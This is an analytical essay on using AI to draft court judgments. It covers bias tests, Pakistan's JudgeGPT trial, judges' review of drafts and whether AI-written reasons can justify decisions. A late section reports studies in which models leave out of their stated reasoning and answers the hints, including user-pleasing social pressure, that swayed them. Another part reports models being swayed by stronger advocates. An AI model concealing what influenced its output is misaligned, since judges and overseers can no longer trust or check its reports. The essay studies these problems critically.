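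A smaller study, Sierra Liu's *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026), tested five models for two biases and included human results for comparison. The virtuous victim effect is the tendency to see people as more moral because someone has harmed them. The halo effect is the tendency to let one impressive trait, such as a prestigious job, influence unrelated judgments. Liu ran each scenario ten times per model and took the human results from earlier studies, some of which used quite different cases.

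| What changed | Effect in people | Effect in models |
|---|---|---|
| A classmate breaks a student's iPad | Student's moral rating rises 0.5 points out of 9 | Rises 0.5 to 1.9 points |
| The company that discriminated is prestigious | Compensation is 3 times as high | 1.6 to 3 times as high |
| The embezzler is a doctor, not a receptionist | Sentence is 8 months longer | From 3 months shorter to 13 months longer |
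| The expert witness is from a less prestigious university | Death sentence rated 1.5 points more likely out of 10 | 0.1 to 0.6 points more likely |

The models favored the victim at least as much as people did but were mostly less influenced by prestige. Liu also tested whether models give a lower rating to a sexual assault victim who had at first consented to intimacy, as people in an earlier study did. None did, but only two models answered both versions of the question, and they gave the victim the highest possible rating each time.

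Some of these effects are arguably not biases. A doctor who steals from patients abuses their trust, and many legal systems treat that as a reason for a longer sentence. A large award may also be necessary to deter a rich company. It is harder to justify the variation within a single model, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose awards in the discrimination case ranged from $20 million to $325 million.

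Other tests found bias in directions people might not expect. In *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, models found the defendant guilty in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for human mock jurors, and both were biased against white defendants. *Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* reports that six models recommended longer sentences on average for heterosexual than for LGBTQ defendants, mostly in scenarios where sexual orientation mattered to the context. Courts that test only for bias against disadvantaged groups could miss these biases.

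### Where a draft's values come from

Developers choose most of a model's training data. Published judgments contain what Posner calls the "official story" of law, the reasons judges gave, which may differ from what persuaded them. The judgments can also favor one side. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) argues that systems for predicting criminal verdicts usually learn from facts as the prosecution stated them, and so lean toward guilty verdicts. It proposes a second AI agent that acts as a defense lawyer and disputes assumptions before the system decides. A court could add this step without retraining the model.

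Developers then tune the model toward the answers they prefer. Rizner suspects that such choices explain why models disagreed sharply about breaking contracts. A court can influence this stage by training its own version, as Shenzhen did, but that version still inherits much of what the original developer built in.

Courts have more control over the instructions, at least if the supplier lets courts see and change them. But the effects of an instruction are hard to predict. In Rizner's experiment, telling the models to act as the client's attorney made Claude Opus 4.1 recommend breaking the contract 24 percentage points more often and Gemini 2.5 Pro 21 points less often. An instruction that a court has tested on one model may therefore have the opposite effect on the model that replaces it.

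The choice of precedents may be the easiest way for values to enter a draft unnoticed. In the human rights experiment, changing the legal material given to the models changed many of their outcomes. If a search tool in a Czech custody case returned mainly judgments from 2012, the draft would probably favor mothers more than one based on recent judgments. Every citation could be genuine, and the judge would have little reason to suspect a problem. Courts can reduce this risk by controlling the database and showing judges which decisions the search left out.

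### Who can change the model

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without direction from the government, the parties or anyone else. A minister who called a judge about Maria's claim would obviously violate it. A ministry that ran the court's drafting tool could influence thousands of such claims by changing one instruction, even if it only wanted to make judgments shorter or more uniform. The change would alter the drafts that many judges start from, although no judge would receive an order and each could still reject the draft.

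The danger is greatest where the government is also a party. Suttle (2026) reports in *Judge Dread?* that the British government plans AI assistants for "research and case analysis" in the Crown Courts, which try serious crimes in England and Wales. The state prosecutes most of those cases. Even if officials never interfere, a defendant could reasonably ask who decides what the assistant treats as important.

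Even a private vendor with no interest in any particular case can affect judgments by accident if it changes a model for commercial reasons. The tests of written rules showed that a model's answers can shift within weeks without an announced new version. Rizner, who works for a legal software company, recommends disclosing the model and the prompts and checking important advice on several systems. The parties to a contract could also agree in advance on a "model of record". That might suit arbitration, but it would not help a defendant like Tom, who has no say in the software his court uses.

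*AI Jurisprudence*, an article on automated judging in the United States, argues that judges should lead in setting the rules for their own use of AI. This would keep ministries and vendors from deciding those rules, but judges would also need a way to check the models they use. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) turns the test with 65 details into free software that requires no programming skills. A court could run it before adopting a model and again after every update. For use outside Chinese criminal law, the court would have to supply its own cases.

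Courts can also prevent unannounced changes by running a model with downloadable weights on their own computers and keeping the same version. But these models may be easier to sway. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* had AI advocates of varying skill argue both sides of 15 appeals that had divided real judges. The stronger advocate won about 60% to 63% of the time when the leading closed models decided, and 64% to 70% when the larger downloadable ones did. The best advocate beat the worst from 63% to over 90% of the time, depending on which model decided.

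Since each advocate argued both sides, assigned at random, these differences reflect the advocacy rather than the merits of the cases. A party who can afford a better lawyer or a better AI would benefit. Parties may also word their filings specifically to sway a model, and the sanctions courts have imposed for fabricated citations do not address this problem.

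## What happens to judges' work when AI helps them write

A biased or mistaken draft has no legal effect until a judge signs it. Courts that use AI therefore rely on judges to catch errors and bias, and hope that reviewing a draft takes less time than writing one. A large experiment in Pakistan tested whether AI help lets judges finish more cases. Much less is known about how many of a draft's mistakes judges catch.

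### The JudgeGPT trial

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union, and had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) built an AI assistant, JudgeGPT, with the country's judiciary and tested it on 1,559 trial judges from 118 district courts. The researchers randomly divided these judges, who had volunteered and made up about half of all trial judges in Pakistan, into three groups.

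| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Logins per judge | Prompts per judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored training | 1,197 | Yes | How to use JudgeGPT | 56 | 212 |
| General training | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | 0 | 0 |

JudgeGPT ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models and used retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When a judge asked a question, the software searched 128,292 Pakistani court opinions and 943 statutes for matching keywords and gave the model the ten best passages. The model answered with footnotes linking to the passages. It had hidden instructions to cite only cases it had received. This should reduce fabricated citations, but the researchers did not report how many remained.

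The tailored course had six 90-minute online lectures, held in the evening over three weeks, with homework and a final project. Judges practiced research, summarizing and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check its answers against the sources. The general course covered legal search tools, machine learning and AI bias, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT.

Only about a quarter of the judges had been familiar with LLMs before the trial, and the tailored course greatly increased their use of the tool. Judges who got the tool with just the general course sent about an eighth as many prompts as those who got it with the tailored course. Telkom University's *Pakistani judges give their verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), a repost of an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum, reports Mehmood's observation that judges without the tailored course tended to stop using the tool after about a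 month.

Use of JudgeGPT later declined overall. In March 2025, 692 of 1,326 registered users logged in, but in May 2026, 234 of 1,531 did. Some may have moved to newer chatbots. Many judges already had access to one, since 55% of the control group said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT with whatever judges had found for themselves, and provides little evidence about what would happen in a court without any AI.

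### Why the researchers counted cases by district

In the median district, about a fifth of the judges began the tailored course in March 2024. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that this raised the number of resolved cases by 1,848 a year, or 6.3% of the average. Judges did not report working longer hours.

Pakistan's official statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers tested whether output rose more in 2024 in districts where a larger share of judges had taken the March course. The control group and the general-training group only started in February 2025, after the period covered by the latest statistics, so the 6.3% does not come from comparing the three groups. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* concludes that most of the gains disappear without targeted training. The trial supports this conclusion for how much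 judges use the tool, but it provides no separate estimate of how many cases they resolve with JudgeGPT and only general training.

Comparing districts also weakens the randomization. According to the trial's registered plan, also called *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in the first wave. The researchers randomly chose 487 for the March course and made the other 492 wait until September. But the share of trained judges in a district depended partly on how many had signed up there, which was not random. Courts with many volunteers might have sped up without the course. The researchers found no significant differences between districts before the trial, and the estimate stayed positive when they left out any one region. Still, their models adjust for the number of judges in a district, not the number of volunteers. With records for each judge, they could have compared the 487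 with the 492 directly between March and September.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. It implies that each trained judge resolved about 460 more cases a year, an increase of a third, but these judges sent only a little over 200 prompts each in the first 40 weeks, which works out to roughly two extra cases per prompt. Judges may have reused one template in many similar cases or used other chatbots, but part of the increase probably has another cause.

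The paper's summary statistics also list a mean of 1.68 and a maximum of 48 for the share of trained judges in a district, which should lie between 0 and 1. If those values entered the main calculation, a few large courts could have influenced the result far too much. An alternative calculation based on the logarithm of the number of trained judges also showed an increase, but the increase was only borderline statistically significant.

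David Autor, an economist at MIT, told IEEE Spectrum that the 6.3% figure was credible and likely to grow as judges used the tool more. JudgeGPT plausibly helped, but the exact figure needs confirmation from later years or from records of individual judges. The researchers' estimate that the tool saves $38.50 for every dollar spent running it also needs confirmation. It assumes that eight judges with JudgeGPT could replace ten without it, and it leaves out the wages of the people who built and maintain the tool.

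### Shenzhen's 744 cases

Shenzhen's courts report a much larger increase. According to Zheng, they announced that each judge handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 (50%) more than in 2024. But there was no control group of similar judges working without the AI system, and simpler cases, more filings or changes in staffing could also explain some of the increase. The system had also been running since June 2024, so the 2024 average already includes several months of AI use.

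Pakistan's national figures show how misleading such a comparison can be. Its trial courts closed 3.30 million cases in 2023 and 4.96 million in 2024, also a rise of 50%. Even if the trial's estimate is right, JudgeGPT accounts for only a small part of that rise. Without the comparison between districts, supporters could have credited the tool with the whole increase.

### What appeals and writing scores can show

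Faster decisions don't help if more of them are wrong. In Pakistan, losing parties filed about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. In a district with typical exposure to the training, that rate fell by less than 1%, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.08). If the estimate is right, though, a rise in appeals is unlikely. The appeal rate would probably have gone up if the tailored course had led to many obviously bad judgments.

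Less obvious mistakes might not show up in these figures. About 98% of cases had no appeal, and some of the losers may have lacked the money or knowledge to object. If a well-written judgment convinces Tom that his text message was worthless as evidence, he may not appeal even though he did pay Maria the €1,500. The appeal rate would also fall if the additional cases were simple ones that hardly anyone appeals. Knowing how often higher courts overturned the judgments would be more informative, but Mehmood and colleagues expect that to take several years.

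They also examined about 4,000 judgments that judges had submitted through the courses. GPT-5-mini compared each judge's judgments from before and after the course for clarity, presentation of the facts and legal reasoning. It preferred the later judgment in 59% of comparisons for judges with tailored training and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers who read 90 of the pairs agreed with the model 71% of the time and with each other 73% of the time, leaving out ties, so the model seems to be about as good at this comparison as a lawyer.

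However, the result is statistically weak and rests on only 259 judges. The lawyers saw only the two texts, so they could have found a judgment clear and well reasoned even if it omitted the loser's best evidence. Judges may also have submitted work they were proud of. Length, readability, the number of legal references and the language about women and Islam did not change measurably. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology in Australia, told IEEE Spectrum that the courts had become faster but that it was unclear whether the quality of justice had improved.

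### What judges asked JudgeGPT to do

In the chat logs, judges used nearly 60% of their prompts to ask for information about law or procedure. In about a fifth, the judge had already settled the substance and wanted the model to write or edit the text. In another fifth, the judge handed over substantive work, such as choosing the outcome, finding the reasons or writing an order with little guidance. In one of these, a judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked, "what should be the fate of case?"

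An LLM sorted the prompts into these categories without seeing JudgeGPT's answers, and nobody recorded what the judges did next. The judge in the brothers' case may have already decided and wanted a second opinion. But a question that looks like a request for information can settle a case. If Maria's judge asks whether a vague message is enough to prove payment and accepts the answer, little is left to decide.

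The tailored course shifted use toward improving and summarizing text and away from open legal questions, where AI answers are more likely to be made up and are harder to check. According to Telkom University's repost, it also lowered the share of prompts that handed over too much. The number of such prompts probably still rose, since a fifth of 212 prompts is about 42, and judges with general training sent only 25 prompts in total. A course can teach judges to use AI more carefully and still lead them to hand over more decisions because they use it much more.

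### How a draft affects the judge who reviews it

The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month and spent about 16 hours a week on legal research and writing. That is a little over half an hour per case, and the judge has to review any draft within that time.

Automation bias can make a judge's review of an AI draft superficial. *AI Literacy for Legal AI Systems* (2025) attributes this bias partly to the belief that AI is infallible and partly to designs that make software seem human. A judge may accept a wrong statement because the rest of the draft is good. She is even less likely to notice an omission, because checking every sentence in the draft would not reveal it.

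Anchoring can affect even a judge who distrusts AI. If a draft awards an injured cyclist €5,000 and the judge would have chosen €10,000 on her own, she may raise the award to €6,000 and feel that she has corrected the draft. Thomson Reuters cites research from Cornell and Vanderbilt universities in which anchoring influenced the decisions of 167 US federal magistrate judges. Martin (2026), in *The AI Law Professor*, argues that an AI draft is an especially seductive anchor because it looks just like a lawyer's work. This is plausible, but it is an opinion, not a measurement.

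The timing of AI advice seems to matter. In laboratory experiments, volunteers judged defendants with help from a supposed AI system. Wrong advice made them less accurate, particularly when they received it before forming their own view. This favors the order used in Shenzhen, where the judge decides before the model writes.

That order has a risk, because judges who write their own reasons sometimes find that the reasons do not hold up, and change their minds. A model can produce plausible reasons for almost any outcome, so a judge who relies on it may never discover that the reasons are weak. In HKU Bulletin's *Technology in the Courtroom*, John Zhuang Liu said that judges with such a convenient tool may be less likely to "write and think thoroughly". Liu and Li's experiment with real judges gave mixed evidence, so the risk is reasonable to suspect, but no one yet knows how large it is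 or which judges it affects most.

Judges readily override risk scores, which is some evidence that they do not simply follow a machine's advice, but rejecting a draft takes more work than overriding a score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite research showing that workload affects how people respond to automated advice, and courts usually turn to AI drafting because their judges have too much work.

Experiments with law students suggest that the kind of AI help matters. In *Building a Better Lawyer*, Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024) had 206 students find passages in legal complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, and rate the complaints' quality. When AI highlighted parts of the text, students finished 30% faster with no measurable loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference, and combining the two saved less time than highlighting alone. Highlighting may work better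 because it sends readers to the original document, but readers could also skip whatever the software left unmarked.

In an earlier study that Nielsen and colleagues describe, two legally trained employees checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the model cut the average time from 148 to 83 seconds, and the employees said it also increased their trust in the summaries. More trust is useful only if the summaries are accurate, since otherwise it makes mistakes easier to miss.

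### An illustration: 10,000 drafts

Suppose a court uses AI for 10,000 drafts a year, and 2% of them contain a serious error, such as a wrong outcome or a missing piece of decisive evidence. If judges catch 80% of these 200 errors, they sign 40 judgments with serious errors. These numbers are invented, but a court would need to know how often its AI drafts contain serious errors and what share of those errors its judges catch.

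| Drafts with a serious error | Share that judges catch | Wrong judgments signed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (2%) | 80% | 40 |
| 200 (2%) | 50% | 100 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 80% | 10 |
| 50 (0.5%) | 20% | 40 |

Whether 40 wrong judgments in 10,000 cases is acceptable depends on how often judges make serious errors without AI. AI reduces errors only if that rate is above 0.4%. If it is 1%, the court would have issued 100 wrong judgments without AI, so AI has prevented 60. If it is 0.2%, the court would have issued 20, so AI has doubled the number.

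The last row shows why a better model does not guarantee better judgments. A judge who has read 50 good drafts in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. If she then checks so lightly that she catches only 20% of errors, the court loses everything it gained from the better model.

No court seems to have published these rates for its own drafts. A court could estimate them using closed cases. Researchers would plant errors in drafts and ask one group of judges to review them, while another group decided the same cases without AI. Independent experts would then check both sets of judgments. This would take judges' time but would not put any real party at risk.

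### What could make review work

A judge can record a tentative decision before she sees an AI draft. This keeps the draft from anchoring her first view, provided she has read the evidence herself and not just an AI summary. Schlegel gives similar advice from a judge's perspective in *When the Tool Shapes the Thinking*, warning that AI can start to shape the analysis if judges use it before reviewing the record and hearing arguments.

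But writing down an outcome may make her more attached to it. She could reduce that risk by noting what would change her mind. In Maria's case, the note might be "Payment not proven, unless Tom can show where he got the cash." She could then ask the model for the best argument for Tom before it drafts anything for Maria. Such notes would also let the court count how often judges changed their decisions after seeing a draft.

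Checking every citation is a good defense against invented cases. Software can confirm that a case exists, and links like JudgeGPT's footnotes make it quicker to read the cited passage, but a person still has to judge whether the passage supports the draft. The check also covers only what the draft cites, so it would miss a precedent that could have helped Tom if it ranked eleventh in a search that returned ten passages. A draft with perfect citations may look more reliable than it is, so judges should check the facts against the file separately.

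A second reader helps most if they catch mistakes the first one missed. In the illustration, a second reader who independently caught 80% of errors would reduce the 40 wrong judgments to eight. If both readers overlooked the same things, there would still be 40. A clerk who knows the judge has approved a draft may read it less critically, and the judge may be less careful because she knows the clerk will read it. It would be better to give the second reader the case file before the draft.

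AI could also check drafts for mistakes. A US federal judge writing in Judicature describes an interest in using it to review chambers' own work, as well as to summarize evidence and draft factual findings. If the judge writes the draft herself, she isn't anchored by a machine's version, and she can easily ignore a bad suggestion. But this would save the court less time than having AI write the draft. If AI does write the draft, the court should use a different model to review it, although models that learned from similar texts may miss some of the same mistakes.

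Training clearly changed how Pakistani judges used AI, but the trial did not measure whether they became better at finding errors. Practice on drafts with planted mistakes might help more than warnings, because judges would learn which mistakes they miss. Schlegel suggests that judges start with issues where they already know the answer. This is a good way to learn what the tool gets wrong, but judges also need practice with cases where they cannot spot the error from memory.

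These checks use up some of the time that AI saves. A court that wants judges to do them should measure how long a proper review takes before raising the number of cases judges must finish. If it bases the new target on how fast the model can write, judges will have to review less to meet it.

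## Whether AI-written reasons can justify a decision

Even a judge who catches every mistake in an AI draft signs reasons she did not write. A good argument is equally good whoever wrote it, but authorship still matters because courts also give reasons to show the losing side that they listened, to let people know how they will rule in later cases, and to make judges test their own conclusions.

### An answer to the losing side

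The legal philosopher Lon Fuller explained in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978) why people expect a kind of rationality from judges that they do not expect from voters. People take part in a court case by presenting evidence and arguments. Fuller wrote that their participation becomes a farce if the decision is not even presented as rational. A judge, unlike a voter at a campaign speech, must not sleep through a lawyer's argument, because that argument is the client's only way to influence the decision.

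European courts must give reasons for their decisions under the right to a fair trial in Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, though they need not answer every argument in detail. In *Ruiz Torija v. Spain* (1994), decided by the European Court of Human Rights, a landlord had sued in 1988 to evict a tenant from a bar because it contained gaming machines that belonged to a third party. The tenant argued, among other things, that the claim came too late, since the law allowed fifteen years and the tenant had kept such machines for much longer. The first court ruled for him on other grounds. The appeal court ordered his eviction without mentioning the time limit.

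The European Court of Human Rights found a violation by eight votes to one, without deciding whether the landlord had sued too late. It was enough that the tenant had raised the point clearly and would have won if he was right. The appeal judgment did not show whether the judges had rejected his argument or overlooked it. The court's *Guide on Article 6 of the Convention* (2024) describes a similar case from 2023, in which Azerbaijani courts cancelled a man's title to property without considering whether the claim against it was out of time. The duty to give reasons even covers a refusal to refer a question to the EU's Court of Justice, according to *The obligation to give reasons for a refusal* (2026).

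A model instructed to answer every argument would probably have included a paragraph on the time limit. That is an advantage, because busy courts often tell the loser very little, and a model could give a fuller answer in minutes. Wald (1995), in *The Rhetoric of Results and the Results of Rhetoric*, reported that US federal appeals courts decided 74% of cases on the merits with unpublished opinions, often just a few sentences long. Wald, a judge on one of these courts, thought such opinions signaled to losers that they had never had a real chance.

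But that paragraph would also have hidden the possibility that the appeal court's judges had not considered the argument. Their silence was evidence of this and gave the tenant grounds to complain. If a model supplies every answer, the judgment looks the same whether or not a judge has thought about the time limit.

The legal duty to state reasons offers little protection against this. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) describes it as a formal duty, which requires courts to address the essential arguments but does not require their reasons to be correct. The European Court of Human Rights intervenes when reasons rest on an error so obvious that no reasonable court could have made it, but a fluent draft will rarely contain such an error. Brazil and Mexico require more thorough reasons, while common law countries have no general duty. Even a stricter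 duty would mostly concern the text, which a model is good at producing.

### A rule for later cases

Schauer explains in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009) that a reason is nearly always broader than the decision it supports. If someone carries an umbrella because rain is forecast, others will expect them to carry it whenever rain is forecast. A court that gives a reason likewise commits itself to following it in later cases, unless it can point to a relevant difference. Schauer compares this to making a promise.

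In Maria's case, the judge could hold that Tom's message was too vague to prove payment, or that a message naming no sum can never prove payment. Both reasons lead to the same order against Tom. But under the broader reason, a debtor whose lender had written "Got half of it, thanks" would also lose.

A signed judgment commits the court no matter who wrote it, so reasons drafted by AI can still serve this function. But the judge may make the promise without noticing. While she checks whether the draft is right about Tom, she may overlook the word "never", which matters only to people who are not in the case. Judges have made overly broad promises without AI. In 1948 the US Supreme Court refused to enforce agreements that barred people of certain races from buying homes, reasoning that enforcing private discrimination makes it an act of the state. According to Schauer, the court was unwilling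 to apply that reasoning in later cases about wills and trespass.

### Errors that others can find

Linna and Linna argue that the parties, higher courts and the public must be able to check every step of a decision. AI drafting does the least harm to this function. If a judgment counts fifteen years from the wrong date, a lawyer can show the error whether a judge or a model made it.

But readers can check only what the judgment contains. A higher court that relies on the stated facts will not learn of a message that the draft left out. The human rights experiment also showed that well-written reasons are only a weak sign that the outcome is right.

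### When a judgment "won't write"

American judges say that a judgment "won't write" when they cannot find acceptable reasons for the result they had planned. Wald considered writing a truer test of a decision than the judges' vote after the hearing. She said it was not so unusual for a judge to change the reasoning, or even the result, halfway through writing.

The time limit in the Madrid case shows how a model could weaken this test. A judgment that rejects the tenant's argument might say:

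> The landlord complains about gaming machines. Bars could not lawfully install them before 1977, so he could not have sued over them earlier. He sued in 1988, well within the fifteen years the law allows. The earlier juke-boxes and billiard tables were different equipment and do not count.

A judgment that accepts it might say:

> The landlord complains that a third party's equipment stood in the bar without his consent. This was already true of the juke-boxes and billiard tables that the tenant had in the 1960s. The landlord could have sued then, so his fifteen years ran out long before 1988. Replacing one machine with another did not give him a new claim.

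Both passages build on arguments that the Spanish government and the tenant made to the European Court of Human Rights. Either could appear in a competent judgment, and a model could write both in seconds.

A judge who wrote the whole judgment herself might notice a problem with the first passage. The appeal court evicted the tenant because a third party owned the machines and shared the income with him, a reason unrelated to gambling. If the owners of the juke-boxes had the same arrangement, the landlord could have sued over those too, many years earlier. The court's reason for evicting the tenant would then support his defense. The judge might find an answer to this or change her mind. If she asks a model for a judgment against the tenant, it may avoid the problem so smoothly that she never notices it.

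Experiments with Chinese judges suggest that this loss is real. In *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, John Zhuang Liu (2018) found that an improper influence had significantly less effect on judges who had to write down their reasons before deciding than on those who decided straight away. When judges delegated the writing, as they might to a law clerk, their bias became stronger. Liu and Li's results are mixed, so it remains unclear whether AI-written reasons have the same effect.

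A compulsory pause for thought reduced bias about as much as writing did, so part of the benefit of writing may come from taking more time. A court that uses AI could require such a pause.

In *Writing, Cognition, and the Nature of the Judicial Function*, Oldfather (2008) reviewed psychological research and concluded that writing usually helps decision-making or does no harm. The main exceptions are probably decisions that depend on impressions that are hard to put into words, because trying to explain such impressions can make people's judgment worse. Deciding whether to believe Tom may be one of them. However, most of the research was not about courts, and Tom would still need an explanation.

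Writing reasons also seems to make judges follow rules more closely. Bar-Ilan University's *Judicial Decision Making* describes a study in which judges who had to justify their decisions in writing relied less on their sense of fairness. People who want judges to bend unjust rules may see this as a drawback.

### What a model's reasons leave out

Stated reasons are faithful if they match what produced the decision. They can be sound without being faithful. Suppose a judge evicts the tenant from his bar because she dislikes gambling, and then finds the argument about the year 1977. A reader can check that argument, but the tenant can't respond to the dislike that led her to evict him.

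To test whether a model's reasons are faithful, researchers ask it a question, then ask again with a hint, such as a remark that the user favors a certain answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably influenced it. The researchers then check whether the model mentions the hint in its chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer.

According to *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), a 2025 study by Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often did not mention the hint, and that for some kinds of hint only 25% of their reasoning was faithful. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher overall rates of faithful reasoning for a range of models, 70% or 83% depending on how the researchers classified the texts. The two classification methods disagreed most, by 43 percentage points, on hints that push a model towards pleasing the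 user. Models also disclosed social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. A judge who tells a model which outcome she prefers is applying this kind of social pressure.

A hint may also appear in a model's reasoning but not in its answer. This happened almost every time with three of the models in *Lie to Me*.

| Model | Reasoning mentions the hint | Answer mentions the hint |
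|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93% | 0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 98% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 98% | 5% |

These figures are approximate because they come from a keyword search, but the gap is too large to be an accident of the method. The gap matters for courts because a draft judgment is the model's answer. Courts that want to know what influenced a draft should therefore keep the model's reasoning too, if the supplier provides it.

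Even the full reasoning may be incomplete. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used measurements of a model's internal activity to predict whether it would use a hint. Measurements taken before the model wrote any reasoning predicted this as well as a second model that read all of the reasoning, and measurements taken afterwards did better. The hint's influence was therefore partly detectable before the reasoning began, but the reasoning may still have affected the answer.

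None of these experiments used case files, and newer models may be more open about what influenced them. How much the results matter also depends on who made the decision. If a model proposed the outcome, its hidden influences are part of why Tom lost. If the judge had already decided, the text should match her reasons, but if she gave the model only the outcome, it can match them only by luck.

A judge can still make a model's reasons her own. A good test is whether she would change the outcome if the main reason turned out to be wrong. If she would keep the outcome and ask the model for another reason, the first one did not justify her decision.

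### Judges rationalize too

Defenders of AI drafting can reply that human judges' written reasons also often fail to reflect how they actually decided. Schauer thinks most lawyers accept that judicial opinions present choices as if the law had compelled them. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list experiments in which judges and jurors were prone to anchoring, hindsight bias and favoring evidence for what they already believed. Judges are unlikely to mention such influences in a judgment.

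Liu and Li (2019), in *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions*, ran experiments separate from their work on Shenzhen and found that legally irrelevant factors can influence serving Chinese judges, who may then use a range of legal techniques to justify the biased result. If reasons could justify a decision only when they reflected how the judge actually reached it, many decisions made without AI would be unjustified too.

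Such influences are easier to expose in a model than in a judge. Researchers can run a model again on an altered case, as they did with the 65 details in Chinese criminal judgments, but they can't make a judge forget a case before deciding it again.

Hendrickx answers the claim that humans are as opaque as AI systems by arguing that people, unlike AI systems, tend to govern their later conduct by the reasons they have given. A judge who has explained why a vague message proves nothing will probably feel bound by that explanation next time. This argument is good when judges write their own reasons, but much weaker when a judge signs a model's reasons, because she may not remember them.

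Liu's experiments suggest that reasons can be useful even if they don't accurately record a judge's thinking, because having to write them first made judges less biased. If judges tend to rationalize, that is a reason to have them write the difficult parts of a judgment themselves. Giving the writing to a fluent assistant could make the problem worse.

### Three ways to divide the work

How much of this a court loses depends on what it asks the judge and the model to do.

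| What reasons should do | Judge decides, model explains | Model proposes, judge adopts | Judge writes, model criticizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the loser that a judge considered his arguments | Only if she considered them before deciding | Only if she does so before signing | Yes |
| Commit the court to a rule | Yes, but the model may choose how broad it is | Yes, but the model may choose how broad it is | Yes, and the judge chooses how broad it is |
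| Let others find errors | Yes, in what the text contains | Yes, in what the text contains | Yes, in what the text contains |
| Make the judge test her conclusion | Mostly lost | Mostly lost | Yes |
| Match what produced the decision | Only if she gives the model her reasons | Unlikely | More likely, but not certain |

Shenzhen's courts have the judge decide before the model drafts the reasons. She still chooses the outcome, but she no longer has to find out whether she can defend it. A court could restore much of that test by having her write the passage on the decisive point, while the model writes the facts, the history of the case and the undisputed law. In the Madrid case, the judge would have to explain in her own words why the juke-boxes did not count.

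When the proposed outcome comes from the model, the judge's own reason for adopting it may be only that the draft seemed convincing. She can avoid this by working through the evidence as if there were no draft, but then the draft saves her little time. Readers of the judgment also cannot tell whether she worked through the evidence this way.

In the last arrangement, AI serves as what Hendrickx calls a "virtual sparring partner". The judge submits her reasoning to the model to check for weaknesses. This could improve the reasons. A model reviewing the Madrid judgment, for example, could have flagged that the argument about the time limit was never answered. But a model instructed to find fault will also produce objections to good judgments, so the judge must be confident enough to reject bad criticism.

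This arrangement is the best of the three for difficult cases, but it saves the least time. In routine cases, letting the model explain the judge's decision may be a reasonable compromise. Judges often write very little in these cases, so they would lose less of the discipline that writing imposes, and the losing side would get a fuller explanation.

However, a court has to decide which cases are routine before anyone has tried to write the judgment. Wald found that some unpublished decisions dealt with questions that precedent did not clearly settle. When a committee of lawyers reviewed unpublished decisions from her court, it questioned the choice not to publish in 40% of cases. A court that lets AI explain its routine decisions could have judges write a random sample of them without AI and count how often the result changes.

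## Who may decide: authority, responsibility and the comparison with law clerks

All three ways of dividing the work leave a human judge in charge. Some scholars doubt that a human judge would be necessary if a model could judge as well, while others think no model should decide a case, however well it reasons. Most of these scholars wrote about automated decisions, and some of their arguments are weaker when a judge reviews a model's draft.

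### Testing an AI judge by its opinions

Volokh (2019), an American law professor, argued for AI judges in *Chief Justice Robots*. He would evaluate a system only by what it writes, not by how it reaches its results. In his test, an AI and, say, ten average judges would write opinions in the same ten cases. A panel of experts, such as retired judges, would read the opinions without knowing who wrote which. The AI would pass if its opinions persuaded the panel at least as often as the average judge's did. To be persuaded, the readers would have to agree with the result, not just admire the opinion's craft. Volokh prefers persuasion to correctness as a standard because experts disagree about which answers are correct.

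The AI would start as an assistant that writes the most persuasive opinion it can for each possible result, then recommends the result whose opinion is most persuasive. In Maria's case, it would compare its best opinion for the full €4,000 with its best one for €2,500. Once judges almost never had to correct its recommendations, the court could promote it to judge, much as law firms promote associates to partners. Volokh thinks this would generally require amending the US Constitution or state constitutions.

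Critics object that judging means following rules, which requires a commitment to them that a machine cannot have. Volokh answers that a judge's oath and integrity are valuable because they help produce fair and sound results, so people should accept a system that produces such results in another way.

A more serious problem is that a panel can agree with an opinion that leaves something out. Volokh would test fact-finding separately, using recorded testimony from cases where the organizers know the truth. That test matters more for disputes like Maria's. Even on questions of law, a developer whose product has to persuade retired judges will train it to persuade them, whether or not its answers are right. Volokh trusts the judges' long experience to protect them from manipulation.

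Persuasive writing may also become a weaker sign of good judging as it becomes easier to produce. Re (2024), in *Artificial Authorship and Judicial Opinions*, expects judges to use AI-enhanced rhetoric to promote their own legitimacy, and the public to grow more cynical to avoid being fooled. Volokh's test would be more convincing if the panel also received the case file and the AI's best opinion for the other side. Volokh could fairly reply that people usually become judges without passing any such test.

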